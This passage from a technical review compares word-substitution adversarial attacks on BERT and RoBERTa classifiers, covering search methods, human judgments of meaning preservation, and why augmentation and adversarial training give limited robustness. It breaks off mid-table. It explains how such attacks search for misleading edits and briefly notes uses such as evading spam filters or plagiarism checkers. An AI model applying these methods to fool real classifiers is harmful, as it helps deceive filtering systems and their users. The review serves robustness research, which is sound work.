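Yoo and colleagues compared search methods using the same edits and constraints. TextFooler uses greedy search with word importance ranking, which ranks the words once and then works down the list. A full greedy search tests every replacement for every word, makes the single best change, and repeats. The number of tests grows with the square of the text's length in a full greedy search, but only in proportion to length in a ranked search. Beam search works like full greedy search but keeps several partly altered texts at each stage, up to eight in the versions Yoo and colleagues tested.

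Genetic search keeps a population of altered texts, 60 in these experiments. In each round it changes a randomly chosen word in each text, picking the replacement that worsens the target model's prediction most, and then combines parts of the more successful texts. Particle swarm search also keeps a population, but it mixes each text with its own best version so far and with the best text found by the whole population. Both searches ran for up to 20 rounds.

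The results below are for BERT on Yelp reviews, with WordNet synonyms as the permitted edits.

| Search method | Attack success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by gradient | 53.7% | 94 |
| Random word order | 53.9% | 118 |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 54.3% | 238 |
| Ranking as in PWWS | 58.2% | 395 |
| Full greedy search | 63.2% | 1,480 |
| Genetic search | 62.1% | 8,257 |
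| Beam search, eight texts kept | 67.3% | 9,674 |
| Particle swarm search | 74.9% | 28,971 |

The swarm search's success rate was 21 points higher than gradient ranking's, but it needed about 300 times as many queries. Real services may limit or charge for queries, so an attacker would often settle for a ranked search. A search that uses fewer queries also misses some adversarial examples, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

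Gradient ranking needs access to the model's parameters. The gradient of the loss with respect to a word's vector shows how strongly small changes in that vector would affect the loss. Yoo and Qi, who use this ranking in their A2T attack, define a word's importance as the sum of the absolute values of this gradient's components:

$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_1$$

Here *e_i* is the vector of the word *x_i*. One forward pass gives the loss, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all words, so the ranking no longer needs a separate query for each word. When Yoo and Qi put gradient ranking into TextFooler, the time to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews fell from 17,268 to 8,760 seconds. The attack still must query the model to test replacements.

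### How much the model's guidance adds

In the Yelp comparison, taking the words in random order worked almost as well as ranking them. Jin and colleagues, however, had found that TextFooler depended heavily on its ranking. When they chose words at random instead, BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News and from 11.5% to 68.3% on MR.

The two experiments probably disagree because Jin and colleagues held the share of changed words fixed, while Yoo and colleagues let the random-order attack continue until it succeeded or had tried every word. Ranking lets an attack succeed with few changes, but an attack that may change many words can succeed without it. Random order also did worse in one of Yoo and colleagues' other tests, which took replacements from HowNet, another lexical database. It succeeded on 72.3% of Yelp reviews, compared with 91.9% for ranking by deletion.

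Even the random-order attacks used the target model to choose among replacements. Lepekhin and Sharoff (2021), in *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres*, chose edits without using the model. They trained a network to recognise ten genres, such as news, fiction and legal writing, and replaced words characteristic of one genre with words characteristic of others. Replacing 10% of these keywords changed the label of 1.1% of the English texts, and replacing all of them changed 15.5%. A version of TextFooler changed the labels of 33% to 36%. In one case, replacing "this" with "that" changed the label of a charity's membership appeal from "promotion" to "argument".

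This is a fairly strong result for guided search, because the keyword swaps did not have to preserve meaning. It does not isolate the effect of guidance, though, because the two attacks also used different replacement words.

### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

The automatic constraints do not guarantee that the original label is still correct for the altered text. If the sentence encoder in the invented TextFooler example had scored "lukewarm" higher than "balmy", the attack would have returned a review that calls the film lukewarm, which could reasonably be labeled negative.

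Papers that introduce attacks usually include a small human test, often with reassuring results. Jin and colleagues had people label 100 MR reviews and 100 SNLI pairs before and after TextFooler changed them, and the labels agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that crowd workers were only 2% less accurate on its altered IMDB reviews than on the originals. But Jin and colleagues also describe some failures, including a change from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running", which turns an entailment into a neutral pair if the premise mentions only a kid.

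Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, suspected that such tests were too lenient, since people may call two passages similar merely because they share most of their words. They asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and a genetic attack 2.70, well below the paper's threshold of 4. In one review, TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike".

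When a grammar checker was added and TextFooler's similarity thresholds were raised until raters agreed, on average, that its changes preserved meaning, the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. The word-similarity threshold caused most of the drop. Without it, but with the other new constraints, the success rate was 87.1% on IMDB and 74.6% on Yelp.

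Looser constraints also explained why TextFooler had higher published success rates than the older genetic attack. When both used TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of MR reviews and TextFooler's search on 91.1%, though the genetic search used about 40 times as many queries.

### Hauser and colleagues' case against word-substitution attacks

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, extended this criticism to four attacks: TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. They ran each attack against BERT models trained on AG News and Yelp. For each attack, crowd workers saw 100 substitutions in about 11 words of context and rated whether the change preserved meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average ratings were 3.47 for TextFooler, 2.70 for PWWS, 2.55 for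 BERT-Attack and 1.85 for BAE, all below the midpoint of 4.

BAE was rated low even though it had the strictest sentence-similarity threshold of the four. A word can fit its sentence well and still mean something else, and changing one word in a long sentence may barely change the sentence's vector.

An attack usually changes several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often all the changes in a text would be acceptable. They counted a substitution as valid if its average rating was at least 5, "somewhat agree", and an attack as valid if all its substitutions were. If *p*(*i*) is the share of successful attacks that change *i* words, and *p*_val the share of valid substitutions, then

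$$P(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, p_{\text{val}}^{\,i}$$

For TextFooler, 24% of the substitutions shown in context scored above 5. At that rate, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, falling to about 6% for two words and 0.3% for four. Averaged over the number of words the attacks changed, the estimated chance of being valid was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

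Multiplying the probabilities assumes that substitutions in the same text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is false. They expected the true share of valid attacks to be even lower, partly because readers probably become less tolerant as the changes add up. But the share could also be higher. If some texts receive mostly good substitutions and others mostly bad ones, more texts will have only good ones than the multiplication implies. In the extreme case, where every text has either all good or all bad substitutions and all texts have the same number of changes, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. The range of 96% to 99% is therefore uncertain, but most attacks would be invalid by the same standard even in this extreme case.

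### TextFooler's drifting similarity check

Hauser and colleagues also found a flaw in how TextFooler checks sentence similarity. After each substitution, TextFooler compares the new text with the previous version instead of the original. The pseudocode in Jin and colleagues' paper does the same, although their prose describes a comparison with the original.

The sentence can therefore drift far from the original even if every substitution meets the threshold. TextFooler's threshold is equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.878, or an angle of about 29 degrees between two sentence vectors. In the worst case, three substitutions could each turn the vector by that angle in the same direction, leaving the final text about 86 degrees from the original, a similarity of only 0.07.

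Correcting the comparison greatly weakened the attack on ordinary BERT models, with no defence added:

| TextFooler's sentence check | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 88.79% | 91.40% |
| Compare with the previous version | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| Compare with the original | 24.95% | 49.22% |

In its usual form, the sentence-similarity check hardly restricted the attack. Lepekhin and Sharoff found something similar with their genre classifier. When the attack considered 15 replacements per word, it changed the label of 32.9% of English texts with a similarity threshold of 0.84, and 33.5% with a threshold of zero.

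The other attacks were just as sensitive to their constraints. When Hauser and colleagues required a word similarity of at least 0.5, the success rate on AG News fell from 79.43% to 20.72% for BERT-Attack, from 64.95% to 16.38% for PWWS, and from 14.27% to 0.32% for BAE.

These results weaken the claim that BERT fails on nearly every review after harmless rewording. But the corrected TextFooler still succeeded on almost half of the Yelp reviews, so they don't show that BERT is safe. Stricter thresholds, 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, reduced that to 11.09%, but they also exclude some good substitutions. Hauser and colleagues criticize the even higher thresholds that Morris and colleagues chose, 0.9 and 0.98, for the same reason, since raters had accepted some changes with lower scores.

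In some of the remaining failures, the change to the input gives the model little reason to change its prediction. In an example from Morris and colleagues, BERT changed its prediction for "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" when "film" became "films". Yoo and Qi later followed Morris and colleagues' advice to use strict constraints, which is one reason their attacks succeed much less often than those in the original TextFooler paper.

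### How much meaning an attacker needs to keep

A real attacker may not need to preserve meaning exactly. A spammer wants the message to get past a filter and the recipient to understand the offer, so a few clumsy synonyms may not matter. Morris and colleagues accept that the right constraints depend on the situation. They mention people who share illegal PDFs, whose readers know that someone has altered the document and do not care as long as its content survives. But a student trying to deceive a plagiarism checker also needs good grammar.

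Hauser and colleagues' standard is also stricter than the usual definition of an adversarial example, which requires only that the correct label stay the same. "A balmy, funny film with a spotless cast" doesn't mean quite what the original did, but it is still a favourable review, so a classifier that labels it negative has made an error.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested labels directly. They had 378 people judge film and business reviews altered by nine attacks, mixed with unaltered ones. Participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. The differences between attacks were large:

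| Attack | Substitutions rated above 5 out of 7 (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered texts labelled correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order but support different conclusions about TextFooler. Most of TextFooler's substitutions change the meaning somewhat, yet people labelled its texts almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. People labelled BAE's texts little more accurately than if they had guessed between two labels, so many of BAE's apparent successes are probably not model errors.

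Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the share of words changed and how often people gave the correct label. Attacks that changed more words altered the meaning more, but the correct label often stayed the same. The study used only sentiment datasets and texts of up to 50 words. It also sampled small and large changes equally, so the percentages may differ for an attack's typical output. They are likely to be worse for tasks such as SNLI, where a single word can decide the label.

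Some attackers need their altered text to look natural as well as keep its label. Participants suspected a computer of having altered 60.33% of the adversarial texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. For TextFooler the figure was 61.5%. Such suspicion would be a serious problem for someone writing phishing emails, but not for someone attacking a system whose inputs nobody reads. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which threat they have in mind and choose their criteria to match.

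*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which people tried to fool a classifier by substituting words, following explicit rules about validity. They did no better than the leading algorithms at changing the label, preserving meaning or keeping the text natural, but they needed only a handful of queries, whereas an algorithm may need thousands.

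The follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), reports more favourable results for the human substitutions. The words people chose were closer in meaning to the originals than those chosen by any automated attack except the genetic one. People also tended to replace the words that mattered most to the classifier, much as TextFooler does. The two papers together suggest that many adversarial texts are poor partly because the task is difficult. A writer who can change only individual words has few ways to mislead a classifier without also changing the meaning.

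### The words that attacks introduce

Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original words and their replacements occurred in the training data. The table gives the median counts.

| Attack | AG News: original words | AG News: replacements | Yelp: original words | Yelp: replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 4,240 | 19 |
| PWWS | 889 | 24 | 5,715 | 13 |
| BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 4,521 | 3,398 |
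| BAE | 617 | 4 | 4,601 | 44 |

TextFooler, PWWS and BAE usually replace a familiar word with one that rarely appears in the classifier's training data for the task. They try many replacements and keep the ones that lower the correct label's score. These are often rare words, even though the attacks don't select for rarity.

Unlike the other attacks, BERT-Attack uses fairly common replacement words. Hauser and colleagues suggest that its loose constraints give it enough candidates to find common words that mislead the model. They suggest that the other attacks, which have to choose among closer synonyms, depend more on words that are rare or absent in the model's training data.

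Many replacement words are also more common in training texts with a wrong label than in those with the correct one. For each word, Hauser and colleagues found the label under which it made up the largest share of all words in the training texts. On Yelp, 72.79% of the words that TextFooler removed were most common in reviews with the correct label, compared with 44.60% of the words it inserted. For PWWS, the share fell from 74.56% to 33.76%. Hauser and colleagues point out that nobody would be surprised if such swaps fooled a classifier that only counts words.

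## Why augmented examples rarely include the ones an attack finds

Training on augmented text lowers a classifier's average loss on the copies the augmentation method produces. But an attacker needs only one altered text with a high loss, however well the classifier does on the others.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

The worst-case loss on a text is the highest loss the classifier has on any member of the text's perturbation set. If Δ(*x*) is the perturbation set of *x*, the average worst-case loss over *n* texts is

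$$L_{\text{worst}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x' \in \Delta(x_i)} \left[-\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x')\right]$$

The augmentation loss has the same form, but it averages over copies drawn from q(x′ | x) instead of taking a maximum. If every copy belongs to the perturbation set, the average can't exceed the maximum, so a low worst-case loss guarantees a low average loss, but not the reverse.

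Suppose a review has 1,000 equally likely variants. The classifier gives the correct label a score of 0.99 on 999 of them, for a loss of 0.01, and a score of 0.007 on the last, for a loss of about 5. The average loss is 0.015, and the worst-case loss is about 5. Correcting the one bad variant would lower the average by only 0.005.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) writes data augmentation as an average of this kind over random perturbations, and reports that classifiers trained this way are not robust enough to challenging perturbations. It also describes objectives between the average and the maximum, including one that raises each loss to a power *k*, averages the results and takes the *k*-th root. With *k* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and larger values of *k* give high losses more influence. In the example, *k* = 10 gives about 2.5. But the weighting can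 only help if the bad variant is in the sample, and ten random copies would miss it 99% of the time.

### The odds of sampling a failure

By Yoo and colleagues' formula, a text with 20 replaceable words and eight substitutes for each has 9²⁰ − 1 altered versions, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. Suppose the classifier gets one in 1,000 of them wrong. It then has about 10¹⁶ failures on this one text, yet the chance that ten random variants include at least one is

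$$1 - 0.999^{10} \approx 1\%$$

It would take 693 random variants to have an even chance of including a failure.

A greedy attack like TextFooler needs at most 181 queries on the same text, 21 to rank the words and 160 to test all eight substitutes for each word.

A search can succeed with so few queries because the scores show partial progress. Suppose the classifier fails whenever three particular substitutes appear together. A random variant has a (1/9)³ chance, or one in 729, of containing all three. If each substitute lowers the score on its own, a greedy search can find them one at a time. But if the score changes only when all three are in place, it can't guide the search, which will probably miss the failure. A guided search therefore depends on the classifier's scores falling gradually, which they often do.

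Augmenting a whole dataset will produce some copies that the classifier gets wrong. Ten copies of each of IMDB's 25,000 training reviews make 250,000, and at one failure per 1,000, the classifier would get about 250 wrong. These have a high loss, so each affects training more than a copy the classifier already gets right. But the classifier could get all 250 wrong and still have a very low average loss. Even if it learned all 250, each review would still have an enormous number of failing variants that were never in the training set.

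### How common failures are in practice

The rate of one in 1,000 is only an assumption. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, estimated the real rate for BERT and for a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions. They defined a region Ω_r(*x*) as all the variants of a text *x* with at most *r* words replaced. Their measure, PR, is the share of the region that the classifier *F* still labels correctly:

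$$PR(x) = \frac{|\{x' \in \Omega_r(x) : F(x') = y\}|}{|\Omega_r(x)|}$$

A PR of 1 means the region contains no adversarial examples, and 1 − PR is the share of variants that are adversarial.

They allowed up to five substitutes for each word, taken from the HowNet database and filtered by word-vector similarity, and set *r* to 25% of the text's length. These regions are far too large to test in full, so they drew 5,000 random variants for each of 1,000 test texts. With 5,000 samples, the estimated PR for a text has at least a 99.5% chance of being within 2.5 percentage points of the true value.

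BERT had a PR above 0.9 for 90.66% of the IMDB reviews. Yang and colleagues ran their own search-based attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified correctly. It fooled BERT on 899 of them, or 89.9% (the paper's text says 89.7%), replacing an average of 4.5 words in reviews that average 215 words. If the two samples of reviews are comparable, then for at least 80% of reviews, BERT must withstand most random substitutions but still be fooled by an adversarial example that the attack can find.

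The random variants probably had many more changed words than the adversarial ones. There are far more ways to change many words than few, so uniform sampling mostly returns variants close to the limit on changes. In the example with 20 words and eight substitutes, 96% of all variants with up to five changes have exactly five. For a 215-word review, the limit is 53 changes. BERT usually gave the same prediction after dozens of random replacements, but not after four or five chosen using its own scores.

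A PR above 0.9 still allows almost one variant in ten to fail. If one in ten failed, ten random copies would include at least one failure 65% of the time, compared with 1% of the time if one in 1,000 failed. The results therefore show that failures are a minority of variants for most reviews, but not that they are as rare as in the worked example.

Yang and colleagues also randomly chose 200 texts from each dataset and tested every variant of each text with a few changed words. This table gives the share of texts with at least one variant that fooled BERT.

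| Words changed, at most | MR | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 12.7% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 25.9% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 56.5% | 38.5% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 67.5% | Too slow to test | 93.6% |

Failures are much more common in short texts. Yang and colleagues changed only the hypothesis in each SNLI pair, and these hypotheses average eight words. With five substitutes per word, a hypothesis of average length has at most 40 one-word variants, so if the model fails on any of them, it fails on at least one in 40. Some of these failures may not be errors, though, because changing one word can change the correct label.

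*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) tested two attacks that replaced random words in IMDB reviews with WordNet synonyms, changing at most 20% of each review. When the synonyms were chosen at random, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.3%. When the attack chose the synonym that most reduced the score for the correct label, accuracy fell to 41.5%. The drop was about eight times as large with guided choice, but random substitution still caused RoBERTa to misclassify roughly one in 15 of the reviews it had originally classified correctly. An estimated failure rate of one in 1,000 would therefore be too low for changes this heavy.

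Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that search had an even smaller advantage when the rules were strict. They required a word similarity of at least 0.9, which left an average of 0.72 possible substitutes per word, or 2.63 among words that had any. Further checks on grammar and sentence similarity removed some of these. On MR, full greedy search succeeded on 20.6% of reviews, while trying one random substitute at each position succeeded on 11.5%. Going through the positions repeatedly raised the random method's success rate to 17.3%.

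Their random method was partly guided, because it queried the model after each substitution and kept only the changes that helped the attack. Augmentation with random synonyms doesn't query the model, so it would probably find fewer failures. Still, the result shows that the number of variants depends heavily on which substitutions the rules allow. If a review has five replaceable words with two or three substitutes each, the perturbation set has only hundreds of members, and random sampling can find many of the failures that a search would.

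Without the similarity rules, greedy search fooled BERT on every MR review while changing 9.2% of the words. One random pass fooled it on 68.3% of the reviews and changed 50.6% of the words.

Some theorists think the average case deserves more attention than the worst case. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) studies losses based on the fraction of perturbations a classifier gets wrong (1 − PR), because an adversary that always finds the worst perturbation may be unrealistically strong. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) argues that training for the worst case overcompensates for rare events, and instead requires a classifier to be correct on at least a fraction 1 − ρ of the perturbations, where ρ is a chosen tolerance.

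With ρ = 0.1, BERT comes close to meeting this standard on nine in ten of the IMDB reviews Yang and colleagues used, which may be good enough for text from people who aren't trying to fool it. They conclude that well-trained models are usually robust to word substitutions when there is no adversary. But the same BERT failed on about nine in ten reviews against an attacker who could query the model.

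### Edits that augmentation does not make

Sampling more copies from q will eventually produce failures that are rare under q, but it will never produce a wording that has zero probability under q. Such a wording adds nothing to the augmentation loss, so the classifier can classify every copy correctly and still get that wording wrong.

Back-translation with beam search tends to avoid rare words, whereas attacks often introduce them. In an example from Mozes and colleagues, the PWWS attack replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous" in "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which changed RoBERTa's prediction from positive to negative. Back-translation would hardly ever replace "sweet" with "odoriferous". As is common with such attacks, the substitutions may also change the meaning, and some readers might not consider the altered review positive.

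EDA is different because it takes random synonyms from WordNet, the same dictionary PWWS uses. Mozes and colleagues compared how often the original words and their substitutes occurred in the IMDB training data. Random WordNet substitution typically replaced a word that occurred about 2,000 times with one that occurred about 30 times. For PWWS, the corresponding figures were about 1,000 and 80. These are geometric means, calculated from the paper's average logarithms. WordNet synonyms are therefore often rare words even when no attack selects them, so EDA should introduce plenty of rare words.

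The rarity of the words seems to be part of what fools the model. When Mozes and colleagues replaced rare words in the attacked IMDB reviews with more common words of similar meaning, RoBERTa's accuracy under PWWS rose from 41.0% to 75.4%. In their preliminary tests, attacks were also much less effective when restricted to substitutes as common as the original words. But that restriction also left fewer substitutes, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

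EDA is limited more by how few words it changes. At its usual setting of α = 0.1, it replaces two words in a 20-word MR review, too few to reproduce a typical TextFooler attack on BERT, which changed just over three words.

Augmentation can produce a particular two-word substitution, but is unlikely to. If 12 of the 20 words are not stop words and each has ten synonyms, there are 66 pairs of words and 100 ways to replace each pair. Only a quarter of the copies use synonym replacement, so any particular two-word substitution appears in about one copy in 26,400. Wei and Zou recommend four copies per text for a training set as large as MR's.

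EDA changes more words when α is higher or the text is longer. In a 215-word IMDB review, it changes about 21 words, whereas TextFooler needed to change only about 13. EDA could change that many, but it would reproduce the attack's example only if it happened to choose the same words and substitutes and left the rest of the review unchanged.

### Running the attack again after training

Augmentation produces its examples before the classifier has finished training, whereas an attack uses the finished classifier to find its examples. Further training changes the classifier's parameters, so the same attack on the same text may then find a different alteration. Training on all of the old model's failures therefore doesn't guarantee that the new model has no others.

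Yoo and Qi measured the difference using BERT models trained on examples from their A2T attack. They first tested these models on 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled ordinary BERT, then ran TextFooler directly on them.

| Dataset | Old examples classified correctly after training | Fresh attack success, ordinary BERT | Fresh attack success, trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.96% | 85.0% | 66.0% |
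| MR | 57.56% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| Yelp | 87.17% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| SNLI | 41.99% | 97.5% | 92.2% |

On IMDB, only about 6% of the old examples still fooled the model, but the fresh attack succeeded on 66.0% of attempts. On Yelp, the trained model classified most of the old examples correctly but was slightly easier to attack than ordinary BERT.

Much of the apparent improvement on adversarial examples made against an earlier model might have happened without any defence. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on IMDB, attacked it with TextFooler and saved the altered reviews. They then retrained BERT twice on the same data, changing only the random seed. The original model's accuracy on the altered reviews was 3.5%, while the retrained models scored 76.6% and 76.2%. Running TextFooler on the retrained models directly reduced their accuracy to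 1.6% and 2.5%.

Retraining with a new random seed therefore made about three-quarters of the old examples harmless but left the model just as vulnerable to attack. The two papers used different test reviews, so one result can't be subtracted from the other, but the same effect probably explains much of Yoo and Qi's 93.96%. The failures are less specific to one model on SST-2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, where the retrained BERT models classified only about 45% of the old TextFooler examples correctly.

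Si and colleagues recommend generating new adversarial examples for every model under test. They call this "targeted" evaluation, using the word as Liu and Sun do. Some earlier papers tested defences on a fixed set of old examples, and others did not make clear which method they used. A defence can look very strong on a fixed set even if it does almost nothing against an attacker who has access to the defended model.

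In an earlier experiment, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, 2018) used a genetic search to make 1,000 adversarial examples from IMDB's training reviews, added them to the training set and trained an LSTM from scratch. The LSTM classified nearly 100% of the added examples correctly but was no more robust to attacks on the test set. The added examples made up about 4% of the training data, which was evidently enough for the network to learn them.

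Jin and colleagues reported an improvement from adding adversarial examples. But when Morris and colleagues trained five models on each dataset in a similar experiment, robustness varied widely with the random seed and from one pass through the data to the next. Comparing one model trained with adversarial examples to one trained without them is therefore weak evidence of whether the examples help.

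Large language models show a similar difference between fixed and newly generated examples. *MixAT* (2025) compares its usual adversarial training, which generates new attacks as the model changes, with a version that uses a fixed set of attacks. Models trained on the fixed set were slightly more useful on ordinary tasks but much less robust.

An attacker can also switch search methods after the defender has finished training. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a new genetic search that takes its replacement words from word vectors, and describes text classifiers as still vulnerable to such substitutions.

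### Generalisation to unseen variants

A classifier can correctly classify variants it never saw in training. If it couldn't, augmentation would be hopeless, since no training set could hold 10¹⁹ versions of one text. Random copies will leave out almost all of these variants, but the number of variants alone does not show how many the classifier will get wrong.

The example with 20 words and eight substitutes for each has about 10¹⁹ combinations but only 160 individual substitutions. A classifier that learns from one review that "spotless" is usually favourable can apply that to every other review containing the word. If each word affected the score independently, learning the 160 substitutions would be enough to handle every combination. Real classifiers also respond to how words combine, so learning the individual words won't remove every failure, but it leaves far less to learn than 10¹⁹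 separate variants. Whether augmentation introduces the attack's words at all matters more than the number of combinations.

*Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* (Rajput, Feng and colleagues, 2019), a theoretical study of linear classifiers, makes a similar distinction between what augmented data guarantees and what a trained model does. A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, and its margin is the shortest distance from any training example to that boundary. A larger margin means that an attacker has to move an example further to change its predicted label.

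They added copies of the training examples, each shifted by a distance *r* in a random direction, and considered every linear classifier that labels all the originals and copies correctly. If there are *K* copies in *d* dimensions, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the smallest margin among those classifiers is no larger than

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{d}}$$

BERT's internal vectors have *d* = 768 dimensions, so with *K* = 250,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.2*r*. Ruling out margins below half of *r* would take about 10⁴⁰ copies. Random directions are inefficient because almost none of them point towards the boundary in a space with so many dimensions.

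Much larger shifts make the problem easier. If *r* is well above the best possible margin, a number of copies that grows only polynomially with the dimension can guarantee a substantial share of that margin. But if the shifts are too large, some copies land among the examples of the other class, and no flat boundary can separate the two. Rewording has a similar trade-off, since larger changes produce a wider range of examples but are more likely to make the label wrong.

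Rajput and colleagues also proved that *d* + 1 added points, or 769 in this example, can guarantee the best possible margin if whoever places them knows the best boundary. Well-chosen examples can therefore replace an enormous number of random ones, at least for linear classifiers.

These results concern numerical vectors, and neither BERT nor word substitution fits their assumptions. The bound also describes the worst classifier consistent with the augmented data. Training may well find a better one, so the bound limits what the data can guarantee but does not imply that a trained model will be fragile.

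Yang and colleagues suggest that some adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors. If writers chose among synonyms roughly at random, every variant would be text that someone might naturally write, and an attack would only find mistakes the classifier could make anyway. Augmentation that improves generalisation should then also remove some adversarial examples. The assumption that writers choose at random is much more plausible for "movie" in place of "film" than for "odoriferous" in place of "sweet".

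Training on a few rewordings can protect a model against others. When Yoo and Qi added back-translated texts to the IMDB training set, averaging fewer than one per review, the success rate of their A2T attack on BERT fell from 42.9% to 33.1%. So few texts could include almost none of the variants that the attack would later try on the test reviews, so the improvement must have come from generalisation.

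## Measured attack success after model-agnostic augmentation

The fall in attack success rate from 42.9% to 33.1% is one of the larger benefits measured for this kind of augmentation. Yoo and Qi compared augmented and ordinary models 32 times, using two augmentation methods, two models, four datasets and two attacks. The attack success rate was lower for the augmented models in 25 comparisons and higher in seven.

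Yoo and Qi added either texts back-translated through German or copies made with SSMBA to the training data of BERT and RoBERTa. For other models, they added about the same number of adversarial examples instead. They then attacked each model on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts, under strict rules about preserving meaning. The table gives the success rates of the A2T attack, which takes its replacement words from word vectors, as TextFooler does.

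| Model | Training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 42.9% | 20.9% | 25.4% | 53.3% |
| BERT | With back-translation | 33.1% | 19.2% | 24.0% | 48.3% |
| BERT | With SSMBA | 29.5% | 21.1% | 23.3% | 51.0% |
| BERT | With A2T's adversarial examples | 12.7% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 34.3% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 48.4% |
| RoBERTa | With back-translation | 28.9% | 18.3% | 16.1% | 48.6% |
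| RoBERTa | With SSMBA | 24.0% | 21.8% | 19.3% | 48.7% |
| RoBERTa | With A2T's adversarial examples | 12.4% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 8.3% |

Neither augmentation method helped RoBERTa on SNLI. On MR, SSMBA made RoBERTa easier to attack, raising the attack success rate from 18.6% to 21.8%. It also lowered RoBERTa's clean accuracy on MR by about one point, perhaps because some of the augmented copies had wrong labels. That was the largest change in clean accuracy from either method, so the robustness gains elsewhere came with little loss of accuracy on ordinary text.

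Many of the differences are too small to mean much. With 1,000 texts, a success rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 to 3 percentage points, and 13 of the 25 reductions are smaller than this margin. Eight of the 12 larger reductions are on IMDB, where both methods helped both models against both attacks, while the benefit on the other datasets is inconsistent.

The small size of MR can't fully explain this, because SNLI, by far the largest of the four datasets, also gained little. IMDB's texts are the longest, which may matter, but the experiment doesn't separate length from the other differences between the datasets.

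### Attacks that the model did not train on

The models trained on A2T's examples were also tested against A2T, so their large advantage over augmentation in the table may not hold against other attacks. Yoo and Qi also trained and tested models with a variant, A2T-MLM, which replaces words with BERT's predictions from context. Their results therefore also show how well adversarial training with one attack protects against the other. The figures below are changes in attack success rate, in percentage points, averaged over both models and all four datasets.

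| Training | Tested with A2T | Tested with A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|
| With back-translation | −3.4 | −3.3 |
| With SSMBA | −3.1 | −6.2 |
| With A2T's adversarial examples | −21.3 | −6.2 |
| With A2T-MLM's adversarial examples | −6.5 | −28.6 |

Adversarial training lowered attack success by 21 to 29 points against the attack used in training, but by only about six points against the other attack. The smaller reduction was still greater than back-translation's, but by a much narrower margin.

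SSMBA did as well as A2T training against A2T-MLM, and on IMDB it did better. The attack succeeded on 59.6% of attempts against BERT trained with SSMBA, compared with 61.7% after A2T training. For RoBERTa the figures were 57.0% and 69.8%. A plausible reason is that SSMBA and the attack both use a masked language model to choose words that fit the context, so their edits are similar. However, SSMBA's good average depends heavily on IMDB, which accounted for more than four-fifths of the total reduction in attack success. Some of A2T-MLM's successes are probably not model errors, because its replacements can change the correct label.

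Yoo and Qi tested their adversarially trained models on four other attacks: TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and PSO, which combines particle swarm search with replacements from HowNet. They did not run these attacks on the models trained with back-translation or SSMBA. Their paper therefore shows that augmentation can weaken two related attacks under strict rules, but not whether it weakens the attacks that other researchers use most.

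Liu and Sun ran three of those attacks on models trained with SSMBA. They doubled the training set with SSMBA copies and tested on 1,000 texts per dataset, except SNLI, where they used 1,500. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack, so higher is better. A3 is Liu and Sun's own method.

| Attack | Dataset | No augmentation | SSMBA | A2T training | A3 |
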